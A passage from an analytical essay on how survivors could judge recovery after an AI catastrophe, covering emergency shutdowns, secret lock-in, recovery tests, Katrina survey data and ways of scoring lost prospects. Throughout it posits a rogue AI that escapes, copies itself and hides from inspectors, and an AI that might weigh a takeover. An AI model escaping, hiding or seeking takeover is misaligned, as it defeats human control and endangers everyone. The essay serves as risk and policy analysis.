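In the earlier example, a shutdown with a 60% chance of stopping a system that might kill 100 million people would itself kill 20 million. The shutdown is worth it only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 33%. If preparation cut the deaths from the shutdown to 2 million, that threshold would fall to about 3%. A government could then act much earlier, before the system had spread, and each false alarm would kill far fewer people. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI considering a takeover might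 be deterred if it expected people to be willing to use the switch.

Making a shutdown easier to carry out also makes it easier to misuse. In two of the RAND exercises, participants who discussed building shutdown switches into many networked products raised concerns about security and civil rights. A government could use such switches to silence a protesting city, and a hacker could use them to cause the blackout they were meant to make survivable. Switches that work only on the spot, with two people present, would be harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency.

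*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides protection against extinction into preventing disasters, responding before they become global, and being able to survive them if they do. It concludes that it is usually best to spend significantly on all three. If prevention fails 10% of the time, the response then fails 50% of the time, and humanity then fails to survive 20% of the time, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. Halving any one of the three failure rates would halve that risk. The first improvements to a neglected defence are often the cheapest, which is a reason not to spend everything on prevention.

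Food seems an obvious place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed people after global disasters, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends analogue redundancy, or backups that work without computers. A water plant with hand-operated valves could keep running through a shutdown, and its operators would have less need for help from an AI they didn't trust.

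Governments can also decide beforehand who will hold emergency powers, for how long, and which court or assembly can end them. Such limits are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be in office. Gruetzemacher is sceptical of existing plans for keeping governments running after a disaster, because planning for disruption on that scale is politically difficult.

Preparation can't help if the first system to escape is already impossible to stop. Survivors of a catastrophe are too late to prepare for that one, but they can prepare for the next as they rebuild. Fitting manual valves to a new water plant costs much less than adding them after it opens, so the first few years of reconstruction may be the cheapest time to prepare.

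## How could anyone tell that recovery had happened?

Survivors could agree on what recovery means and still be wrong about whether they had achieved it. Greaves describes one such error in a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. People might spend the rest of history hoping for an impossible recovery, and their hope would be reasonable given the evidence they had.

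### Bad news and bad events

Imagine that the resistance finds compelling evidence that nobody can ever overthrow the regime. Everyone's estimate of how good the future will be falls sharply that day. Greaves thinks it is better to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that people only learned about it from the discovery.

Defining a catastrophe by its effect on expected value takes some care, because new evidence alone can change expected value. Greaves compares two ways of working out how much an event changes it. In conditioning, we work out what we should believe about the future once we learn that the event has happened. In counterfactual imaging, we work out how the future would go if the event happened, holding fixed everything that the event doesn't cause.

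For example, suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 0.02 if it is and 0.5 if it isn't, so expected value is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.452

If we condition on the discovery, expected value drops to about 0.02, a loss of 96%. That is enough to make the discovery itself an existential catastrophe, even with Greaves's threshold α at 90%. If we use imaging, the chance that the regime is permanent stays at 10%, because finding evidence of permanence doesn't make the regime permanent, so expected value stays at 0.452. Imaging involves imagining some worlds in which the evidence the resistance finds is misleading, which feels odd, but it separates the discovery's effects from the information it provides.

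The distinction comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave a second one, which holds a small sum. Leaving the second box is good evidence that the large sum is in the closed box, but doesn't cause it to be there.

Greaves doesn't insist on her verdict. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably do no practical harm, since people couldn't make this bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective chances, which would give the same verdict as imaging. But then we would have to choose a level of description for the chances, since they might differ between psychology and political science, and Greaves finds this an unhelpful complication.

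If inspectors report that the last copy of a rogue AI is gone, survivors should expect a better future, but the report itself doesn't make them safer. They became safer when engineers wiped the copy, or, if the inspectors are mistaken, they are in as much danger as they were before the report.

But news can also have effects, and imaging includes those effects. If people learn that a regime is weaker than it looked, more of them may join the resistance, making the regime more likely to fall. A mistaken announcement of recovery could leave survivors worse off than no announcement, because they might reconnect their networks and let the rogue system out.

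### What waiting can show

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating a failure to recover by some date as proof that recovery is impossible. If survivors are still under the same rulers after a century, that shows only that they haven't escaped so far. Anyone who calls the situation permanent also has to explain what prevents escape. Sienicki and Sienicki add that survivors with a low estimated chance of recovery haven't yet failed to recover. By the same reasoning, a 99% chance of recovery doesn't mean that survivors have recovered.

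Waiting does provide some evidence. Suppose people start out thinking it equally likely that a regime is permanent or that they have a 2% chance of overthrowing it each year. After 50 years without an overthrow, the chance that it is permanent has risen to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 73%

After 200 years it is 98%. But if the yearly chance of an overthrow was only 0.5%, it is 73% after the same period. We can't conclude much from the length of the wait unless we know how often regimes like this one fall.

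Botswana shows how a long record can mislead. The Botswana Democratic Party had dominated the country since independence 58 years earlier. In October 2024 it won only 4 of 65 parliamentary seats and gave up power gracefully, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (2025) recounts. Botswana had held elections throughout, so there was never a good explanation of why the party's rule should be permanent, though someone who only counted the years might have thought it was.

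Until a ruling party loses an election, nobody can be sure that it would give up power. According to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), 68 countries had never had a peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election as of 2008. Under one cautious rule, a country counts as a democracy only after such a transfer. This rule rarely leads people to classify a dictatorship as a democracy, but it would have excluded Botswana until 2024, even if the ruling party would have accepted defeat decades earlier. Survivors of an AI catastrophe who required equally strong proof would seldom declare recovery too early, but they might keep treating a free society as captive for two generations.

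Lock-in is much harder to check than a rebuilt factory, which inspectors can visit to count what it makes. The post *What is lock-in?* quotes a definition under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Survivors couldn't observe that probability directly, so they would have to infer it from evidence such as who commands the police and whether anyone has ever removed an official who wanted to stay.

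It is hard to establish that a rogue AI is gone for a similar reason. Suppose inspectors check 3 million computers, chosen at random from a billion, and find no trace of the system. If 1,000 of the billion held a copy, the inspectors would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them (0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05). This assumes that they would recognize a copy if they saw one, which is optimistic if the system is trying to hide.

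### How long to watch

People can test in an afternoon whether they can stop an AI system, and they can test whether they can replace it once another supplier or trained operators are ready. It would be reasonable to wait for at least one change of government before judging whether they can revise the whole arrangement, because new leaders may take office and find that they don't have control.

Inspectors should observe rebuilt capacity for at least a year, since a food supply has to get through a harvest and a winter. Leftover goods could make a failing economy look healthy for much longer. If Rodriguez is right that survivors might live partly on old stocks for up to ten years, inspectors should come back after the stocks have run out. They should probably come back again after about 30 years, when the engineers who remember the old systems have retired.

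No waiting period is long enough to confirm that prospects have been restored, because that criterion concerns the whole future. Survivors can only make an estimate, date it, and revise it as they learn more.

Even a long wait may not produce a single answer. Twenty years after Hurricane Katrina, the head of a New Orleans business organisation told NewsNation that some communities had come back "inarguably better than ever" while others had not come back as they were. Survivors should decide in advance how long to wait before judging recovery. Otherwise a government could keep measuring until it had a good year and then stop.

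### Tests survivors could run

The tests in this table are proposals, not established standards.

| Criterion | Proposed test | What could make a pass misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Regained control | Switch off an AI system that people depend on, run the service without it for a month, then move to another supplier | The operators knew the date and prepared for it, or a copy of the same system took over the work |
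| Rebuilt capacity | Provide food, water, power and medicine for a full year without rationing, emergency decrees or old stockpiles | The weather was kind, or the machinery is wearing out and nobody can replace it |
| Restored prospects | Reverse a major decision that those in power want to keep | They gave way on something they cared little about |

The last of these tests shows only whether later generations can still correct mistakes, which is one condition for good prospects. Survivors could pass it and still face a high risk of another disaster.

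Carrying out the switch is a better test than inspecting a plan for one, because an organisation may have the power to replace a system in theory but not in practice. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses an economic model to predict what happens as an organisation becomes more dependent on an AI system and has fewer alternatives. In the model, the paperwork stays at the level the contract requires while monitoring and efforts to reduce harm decline, so an inspector who read only the documents would see no change. The model also predicts that independent evaluation narrows the gap between the performance vendors report and the performance outsiders measure. Although these are predictions rather than findings, they are a good reason to put someone other than the supplier in charge of the test.

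Which decision is reversed matters just as much. A locked-in regime might let its subjects overturn a parking law. Suppose survivors think there is a 50% chance that they are free, and that a free society would manage a given reversal 80% of the time. If a locked-in regime would also allow a minor reversal 60% of the time, seeing one raises the chance that they are free to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If it would allow a major reversal only 5% of the time, seeing one raises the chance to 94%. Drawing the decision by lot from a list written by the opposition would make the test harder to rig.

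The people in the AI-run case would fail the first test because the systems wouldn't stay off. The emergency-rule government might keep food and electricity flowing for a year without its special powers, but it would fail the last test if anyone tried to vote it out. In the ban case, survivors could show that their ban was reversible without building advanced AI. Parliament could vote to permit one closely supervised experiment and later vote to withdraw the permission, provided that both votes took effect.

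Tests like these can hurt people, so it makes sense for a city to start with one district and keep engineers ready to restart the system. If even that is too dangerous, the survivors can't yet do without the system.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a successful exercise is evidence only about similar conditions. A town that ran its hospital by hand while neighbouring towns sent supplies hasn't shown that a whole country could do the same.

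### Survivors who disagree

Survivors of the same disaster can disagree about whether recovery has happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005. *New Orleans Ten Years After the Storm* (Hamel, Firth and Brodie, 2015) reports a survey that asked residents whether the city had mostly recovered. Overall, 54% said it had, up from 39% in 2010, but the share was 70% among white residents and 44% among Black residents.

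In a Louisiana State University survey of New Orleans residents published that August, 78% of white residents said that Louisiana had mostly recovered, while nearly 60% of Black residents said that it mostly had not (Common Dreams, 2015). HuffPost reported that 37% of Black residents saw a recovery, which makes the gap 41 points. The gap in the other survey was 26 points, though the two questions were about different places.

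Part of the explanation is that white and Black residents had different recoveries. According to Facing South's *INSTITUTE INDEX* (2015), median income rose by $11,000 for white residents and $2,000 for Black residents between 2005 and 2013, and the share of Black children living in poverty rose from 44% to 50%. A year after the storm, 70% of white residents had been able to return to their homes, compared with 42% of Black residents.

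Hamel and colleagues found that 75% of Black residents who had lived in New Orleans when Katrina hit considered their own quality of life at least as good as before the storm, but far fewer thought the city had recovered. Those who thought it hadn't may have been thinking of neighbours who were worse off, or of the poverty that existed before the storm. The question didn't define recovery, so respondents had to decide for themselves what it meant.

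On more specific questions, the usual pattern sometimes reversed. Black residents were more likely than white residents to see progress in public transport (77% against 63%), and about twice as likely to rely on it. After an AI catastrophe, the people who depend on a service would be good judges of whether it works. But impressions need checking against records. Crime in New Orleans was lower than before Katrina, yet residents felt less safe in 2015 than in 2010.

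Hamel and colleagues point out that their survey left out people who never returned after Katrina. The Latino Newsletter reports that New Orleans had 25% fewer residents in 2023 than in 2000, and 39% fewer Black residents, though Katrina may not explain the whole decline. If a quarter of the people whose opinions should count were missing from the survey, and only 20% of them would have said the city had recovered, the share saying so would fall from 54% to about 46%. After a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, most of the people missing from such a survey would be dead.

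Survivors could make their surveys more useful by tracing displaced people, asking separately about control, services and the future, and publishing each group's answers alongside the average. They should also ask whether people had any influence over the rebuilding, because the answers help show whether people have regained control. In the Louisiana State University survey, 65% of Black residents and 52% of white residents said people like them had no say.

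No survey could detect a secret lock-in. In New Orleans, 75% of Black residents were optimistic about the area's future, although most of them thought the city hadn't recovered. The people in Greaves's case might be just as optimistic, and pollsters would record that accurately without learning whether the regime could fall.

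## Should a scarred but surviving civilization be scored as recovered?

The pollsters in New Orleans asked whether the city had "mostly" recovered, so each resident had to decide how much lasting damage was compatible with a yes. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose they govern themselves, have working hospitals and can expect a long future, but half of humanity died and some of what they lost will never come back. Whether they count as recovered depends partly on how we score recovery.

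### Ways of keeping score

The simplest score is a yes or a no. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Every such outcome gets the same mark, whether the survivors' prospects are excellent or only just good enough. Maxipok may work well as a guide to priorities, which is how Bostrom offers it, but it is too coarse to measure recovery because survivors could improve their prospects for centuries without changing their score.

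A finer score is the share of their earlier prospects that survivors have regained. In the earlier example, people whose prospects fell from 0.6 and then returned to 0.4 had regained two-thirds. The share exceeds 100% if survivors have better prospects than before, and it is negative if their future is worse than extinction.

This score puts extinction at zero, which not everyone would accept. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics may not treat the absence of future people as a great loss. People who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may not think extinction would be bad, and some think it would be good because of what humans do to other animals. Many of them would still want to call a permanent world dictatorship a catastrophe, but they would need a different zero, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

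We could also score each criterion separately. The survivors in the shutdown case might get 100% for control, 10% for industrial output and 95% for prospects. Separate scores give much more information than a single number, but we often can't use them to decide which of two societies has recovered further. We could if we averaged them, but then good hospitals could make up for lost freedom. A society that scores 0% for control and 100% on the other two criteria has the same average as one that scores 67% on all three.

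To prevent this, we could use the worst score as the overall score. The shutdown survivors would then get 10%, and only more industry would raise it. But the scores have no common scale, so it isn't clear whether a tenth of the old industry is worse than half of the old political influence. It is easier to grade each criterion pass or fail and count survivors as recovered only if they pass all three.

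### Where to put the threshold

Scoring recovery as pass or fail requires a threshold. Greaves's α, the threshold for an existential catastrophe, could be 90% or 50%, and other people's figures vary even more. In one survey, people working on AI risk were asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. In the online discussion of the results, the survey's author was willing to count a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe. Another participant took "drastically" to mean that much less than half would remain. Someone else wasn't sure whether a loss of even 0.1% might count, since 0.1% of an astronomically valuable future is still an enormous amount. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, but says very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe.

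The size of the loss matters a great deal for survivors who have regained part of their prospects, as these examples show. One person in that discussion had noticed the ambiguity while making forecasts and decided that it didn't matter whether the loss was 5% or 90%, which is reasonable for anyone who expects an AI catastrophe to destroy nearly everything.

| Share of earlier prospects regained | Pass if less than 90% is missing | Pass if less than 50% is missing | Pass if less than 10% is missing |
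|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | No | No |
| 30% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 84% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Greaves proposed losses of 90% and 50% as thresholds for classifying catastrophes, but both are poor thresholds for recovery. Under the 90% threshold, survivors who had regained only 15% of their earlier prospects would count as recovered. Their situation would no longer be as bad as an existential catastrophe, but they would still be missing 85% of their earlier prospects.

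It therefore makes sense to draw two lines, one for existential catastrophe and a much stricter one for recovery. A civilization that falls between them is scarred, because it has avoided existential catastrophe but has not regained what it had. For recovery, a limit of about 10% on lost prospects seems sensible, since the third criterion requires prospects to be only *about* what they were. If the future could be vast, a tenth of it would still be a huge amount to lose, but nobody can estimate prospects precisely enough to apply a limit of 1%.

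### How good the future is and how bad the history was

People who ask whether a society has recovered may want to know how good its future looks, or whether anything has made up for the disaster. Greaves observes that the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami counts as a catastrophe partly because of the deaths it caused. By contrast, we call something an existential catastrophe mainly because of its effects on the whole future. An AI catastrophe with survivors could be terrible in both respects, but the survivors can repair only the damage to the future.

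The distinction affects how we read the earlier comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit (1984, *Reasons and Persons*) thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%. He compared humanity's possible history to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to extinction because it would prevent so much happiness. Other people see little value in the mere sum of happiness but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they expect the highest achievements to lie in future centuries. But these groups could score survivors differently. If the about 80 million people left after the 99% war had fine universities and just laws, someone who cared mainly about science and justice might consider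 them almost fully recovered, whereas a utilitarian would want to know whether the population was likely to grow again.

Neither view makes the 99% war acceptable. Parfit's claim is about which difference is greater, and he states that the 99% war would be worse than peace. But if the survivors fully restored humanity's prospects, a score based only on those prospects would leave out about 8 billion deaths.

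Scoring the whole of history with a simple total wouldn't fix this, because the deaths would barely change the total. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Eight billion deaths are less than 0.0001% of that. Bostrom also points out that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. The graph is accurate, but it doesn't measure how bad those events were.

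A better reason why regained prospects don't cancel the deaths is that those prospects mostly benefit other people. Someone who died in the shutdown gets nothing from the good lives that strangers lead 300 years later. A total utilitarian might add everything up and call the history good overall, but would still have to agree that the same future without the deaths would have been better. A score for prospects should therefore come with a separate record of how many people died and how much the survivors suffered, and we shouldn't subtract one from the other.

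### How people judge Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people see a bigger difference between peace and a nuclear war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% of people dying and everyone dying from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then chose which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. The researchers counted people who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

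The two largest samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Schubert and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five versions of the question:

- The basic version gave only the three outcomes.
- The zebra version was about zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilization version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but didn't kill them.
- The long-term version asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover as long as some people survived.
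- In the utopia version, the survivors return to their original numbers and then live for a very long time in a far happier world without war or crime.

They also gave the basic and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

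| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them to think about the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook what would happen later. The zebra results fit this, because people probably feel less for zebras. The sterilization evidence is weaker, since the American increase could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues also caution that the answers to the basic version may not be people's considered views.

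The utopia version comes close to testing whether a full recovery makes up for the deaths, although it had a different purpose. It describes the future after the 80% catastrophe in the same words as the future without one. Still, 87% of the British participants ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last. The ranking doesn't show how strongly they preferred a history without the deaths. But nearly a quarter of that 87% thought the gap between no catastrophe and a full recovery was greater than the gap between a full recovery and extinction, so for them even a utopia did little to make up for the loss of 80% of humanity.

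### Putting a percentage on the damage

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates damage much like that in the shutdown case. It covers disasters that disable electricity and industry worldwide, and mentions that people might cause one deliberately to stop a rogue AI. The audience at a presentation at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco estimated how much such a disaster would reduce humanity's far-future potential with current preparation, and their mean answer was 16%. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, separately estimated a loss of about 7%.

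Both losses are far too small to be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition. But if recovery means losing at most 10% of earlier prospects, the survivors have recovered by Sandberg's estimate but not by the audience's.

The audience's 16% is uncertain because it depends heavily on how ranges were converted to single figures. People chose one of four ranges: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. Denkenberger and colleagues replaced each range with a figure near its geometric mean. Half of the audience chose the top range, which became 30%, so their answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points. The mean should have been about 7%, the same as Sandberg's, if those people had 12% in mind, and about 31% if they had 60% in mind.

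Estimates for a smaller disaster are even further apart. For the loss of a tenth of the world's industry, the paper uses a mean of 13%, taken from a survey of researchers about a 10% shortfall in food. Sandberg's figure is 0.4%, about thirty times lower. The 13% is also close to the 16% for losing all industry, which is hard to believe, though the two figures came from different groups answering different questions.

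Even a reliable average loss of 16% could mean either a 16% chance that civilization never recovers, with no lasting loss otherwise, or a certainty that the future will be 16% worse. Survivors who rebuilt would escape the damage in the first case but bear it forever in the second. The paper gives reasons to expect some of each. Survivors might never rebuild because they lacked fuel or a stable climate, or they might develop worse values that advanced AI later made permanent. The paper adds that losing industry would delay advanced AI considerably, so the bad values might fade first.

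The numbers may still be good enough for their original purpose, comparing preparation for such a disaster with further research on AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues found that the next dollar would do more good spent on preparation. To reverse that result, they had to make seven inputs pessimistic at once in the model based partly on the audience's answers, and four in the model based on Sandberg's. A rough guess can support a decision to buy emergency radios, but not an official announcement that survivors have regained 84% of their prospects.

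### Should we call them recovered?

One reason to call scarred survivors recovered is that they may still be able to repair what is wrong. If they are free and have working industry, they can train more doctors, resettle empty regions and reform bad laws. A society that can do this has much better prospects than one that can't, even if both look equally damaged today.

No society comes back from a catastrophe unchanged. Japan lost millions of people and an empire in the Second World War and adopted a new constitution afterwards, but hardly anyone would say it still hasn't recovered. If recovery required undoing every loss, no society could recover from a disaster that killed people. Refusing to call a scarred society recovered could also be dangerous, since an emergency government would always have an excuse to stay in power.

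On the other hand, calling survivors recovered makes it easy to overlook what they have lost for good. They might have lost languages whose last speakers died, or distant parts of space they signed away in a peace treaty. Their prospects may also have suffered in ways nobody can see. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, survivors with depleted resources rebuilt everything and were still less likely to reach lasting security.

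People might also make less effort to prevent disasters that they expect humanity to recover from. If a government scored disasters only by their effect on long-term prospects, a disaster that killed 4 billion people but left survivors who recovered fully would score zero, and the government would see no reason to spend anything on preventing it.

It is unclear whether the word "recovery" would make the public see a catastrophe as less bad. Schubert and colleagues found that mentioning recovery and the long-term future made more people see extinction as uniquely bad. But participants only judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. They may have come to think extinction was worse without thinking that losing 80% was any less bad.

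People's priorities may not respond much to such arguments. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. Some first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, which made it more obvious how much worse extinction would be. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for everyone else. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they weighed reducing extinction risks against current issues such as healthcare and education.

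In another experiment by Coleman and colleagues, a 10–15 minute course on expected value also failed to change people's priorities. None of this research was about recovery, so it is only weak evidence that calling a surviving civilization recovered would do little harm. The label would probably affect officials who had to follow a written scoring rule more than it would affect the public.

It seems better to specify what survivors have recovered than to call them recovered without qualification. A description such as "They govern themselves and have rebuilt their industry, but 2 billion people died" is longer but much harder to misuse.

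### Verdicts on the four cases

The verdicts below allow survivors to be missing up to a tenth of their earlier prospects.

| Case | Regained control | Rebuilt capacity | Restored prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Yes | No | Disputed |
| AI-run | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Emergency-rule | Disputed | Yes | Probably not |
| Ban | Yes, if people can lift the ban | Yes | Disputed |

In the shutdown case, the dispute about prospects is mostly about facts. Survivors with a 95% chance of rebuilding would easily pass the test on prospects. They would also pass it using Sandberg's estimate, but not the conference audience's. They pass the test on control only if they have neutralized the rogue system and no longer have to contain it.

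The dispute in the AI-run case is about whose future counts. The people and their chosen successors have not recovered, but Earth-originating life as a whole could have if the AI systems are flourishing.

The survivors in the emergency-rule case pass on control only if control by a small group is enough. One might also question their pass on capacity, since courts that can't restrain the government have lost one of their functions, but it seems simpler to count that loss only under control. The verdict on prospects depends on how likely the government is to rule forever. In the earlier calculation, a 20% chance would leave a tenth of prospects missing, which is right at the limit, and a 90% chance would leave almost half missing. For a government that never steps down, the chance is probably closer to 90%, although people in its fifth year might reasonably hope otherwise.

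People who disagree about prospects in the ban case disagree about values, and they would disagree less if later generations could lift the ban. If nobody can ever lift it, the survivors can't revise an important part of their lives, so it is doubtful that the civilization passes even on control.

Only the survivors in the ban case could count as recovered if survivors have to pass all three tests. If we judged by prospects alone, the shutdown survivors might count as recovered while nine-tenths of their industry was still missing, though few of those waiting for medicine would agree.
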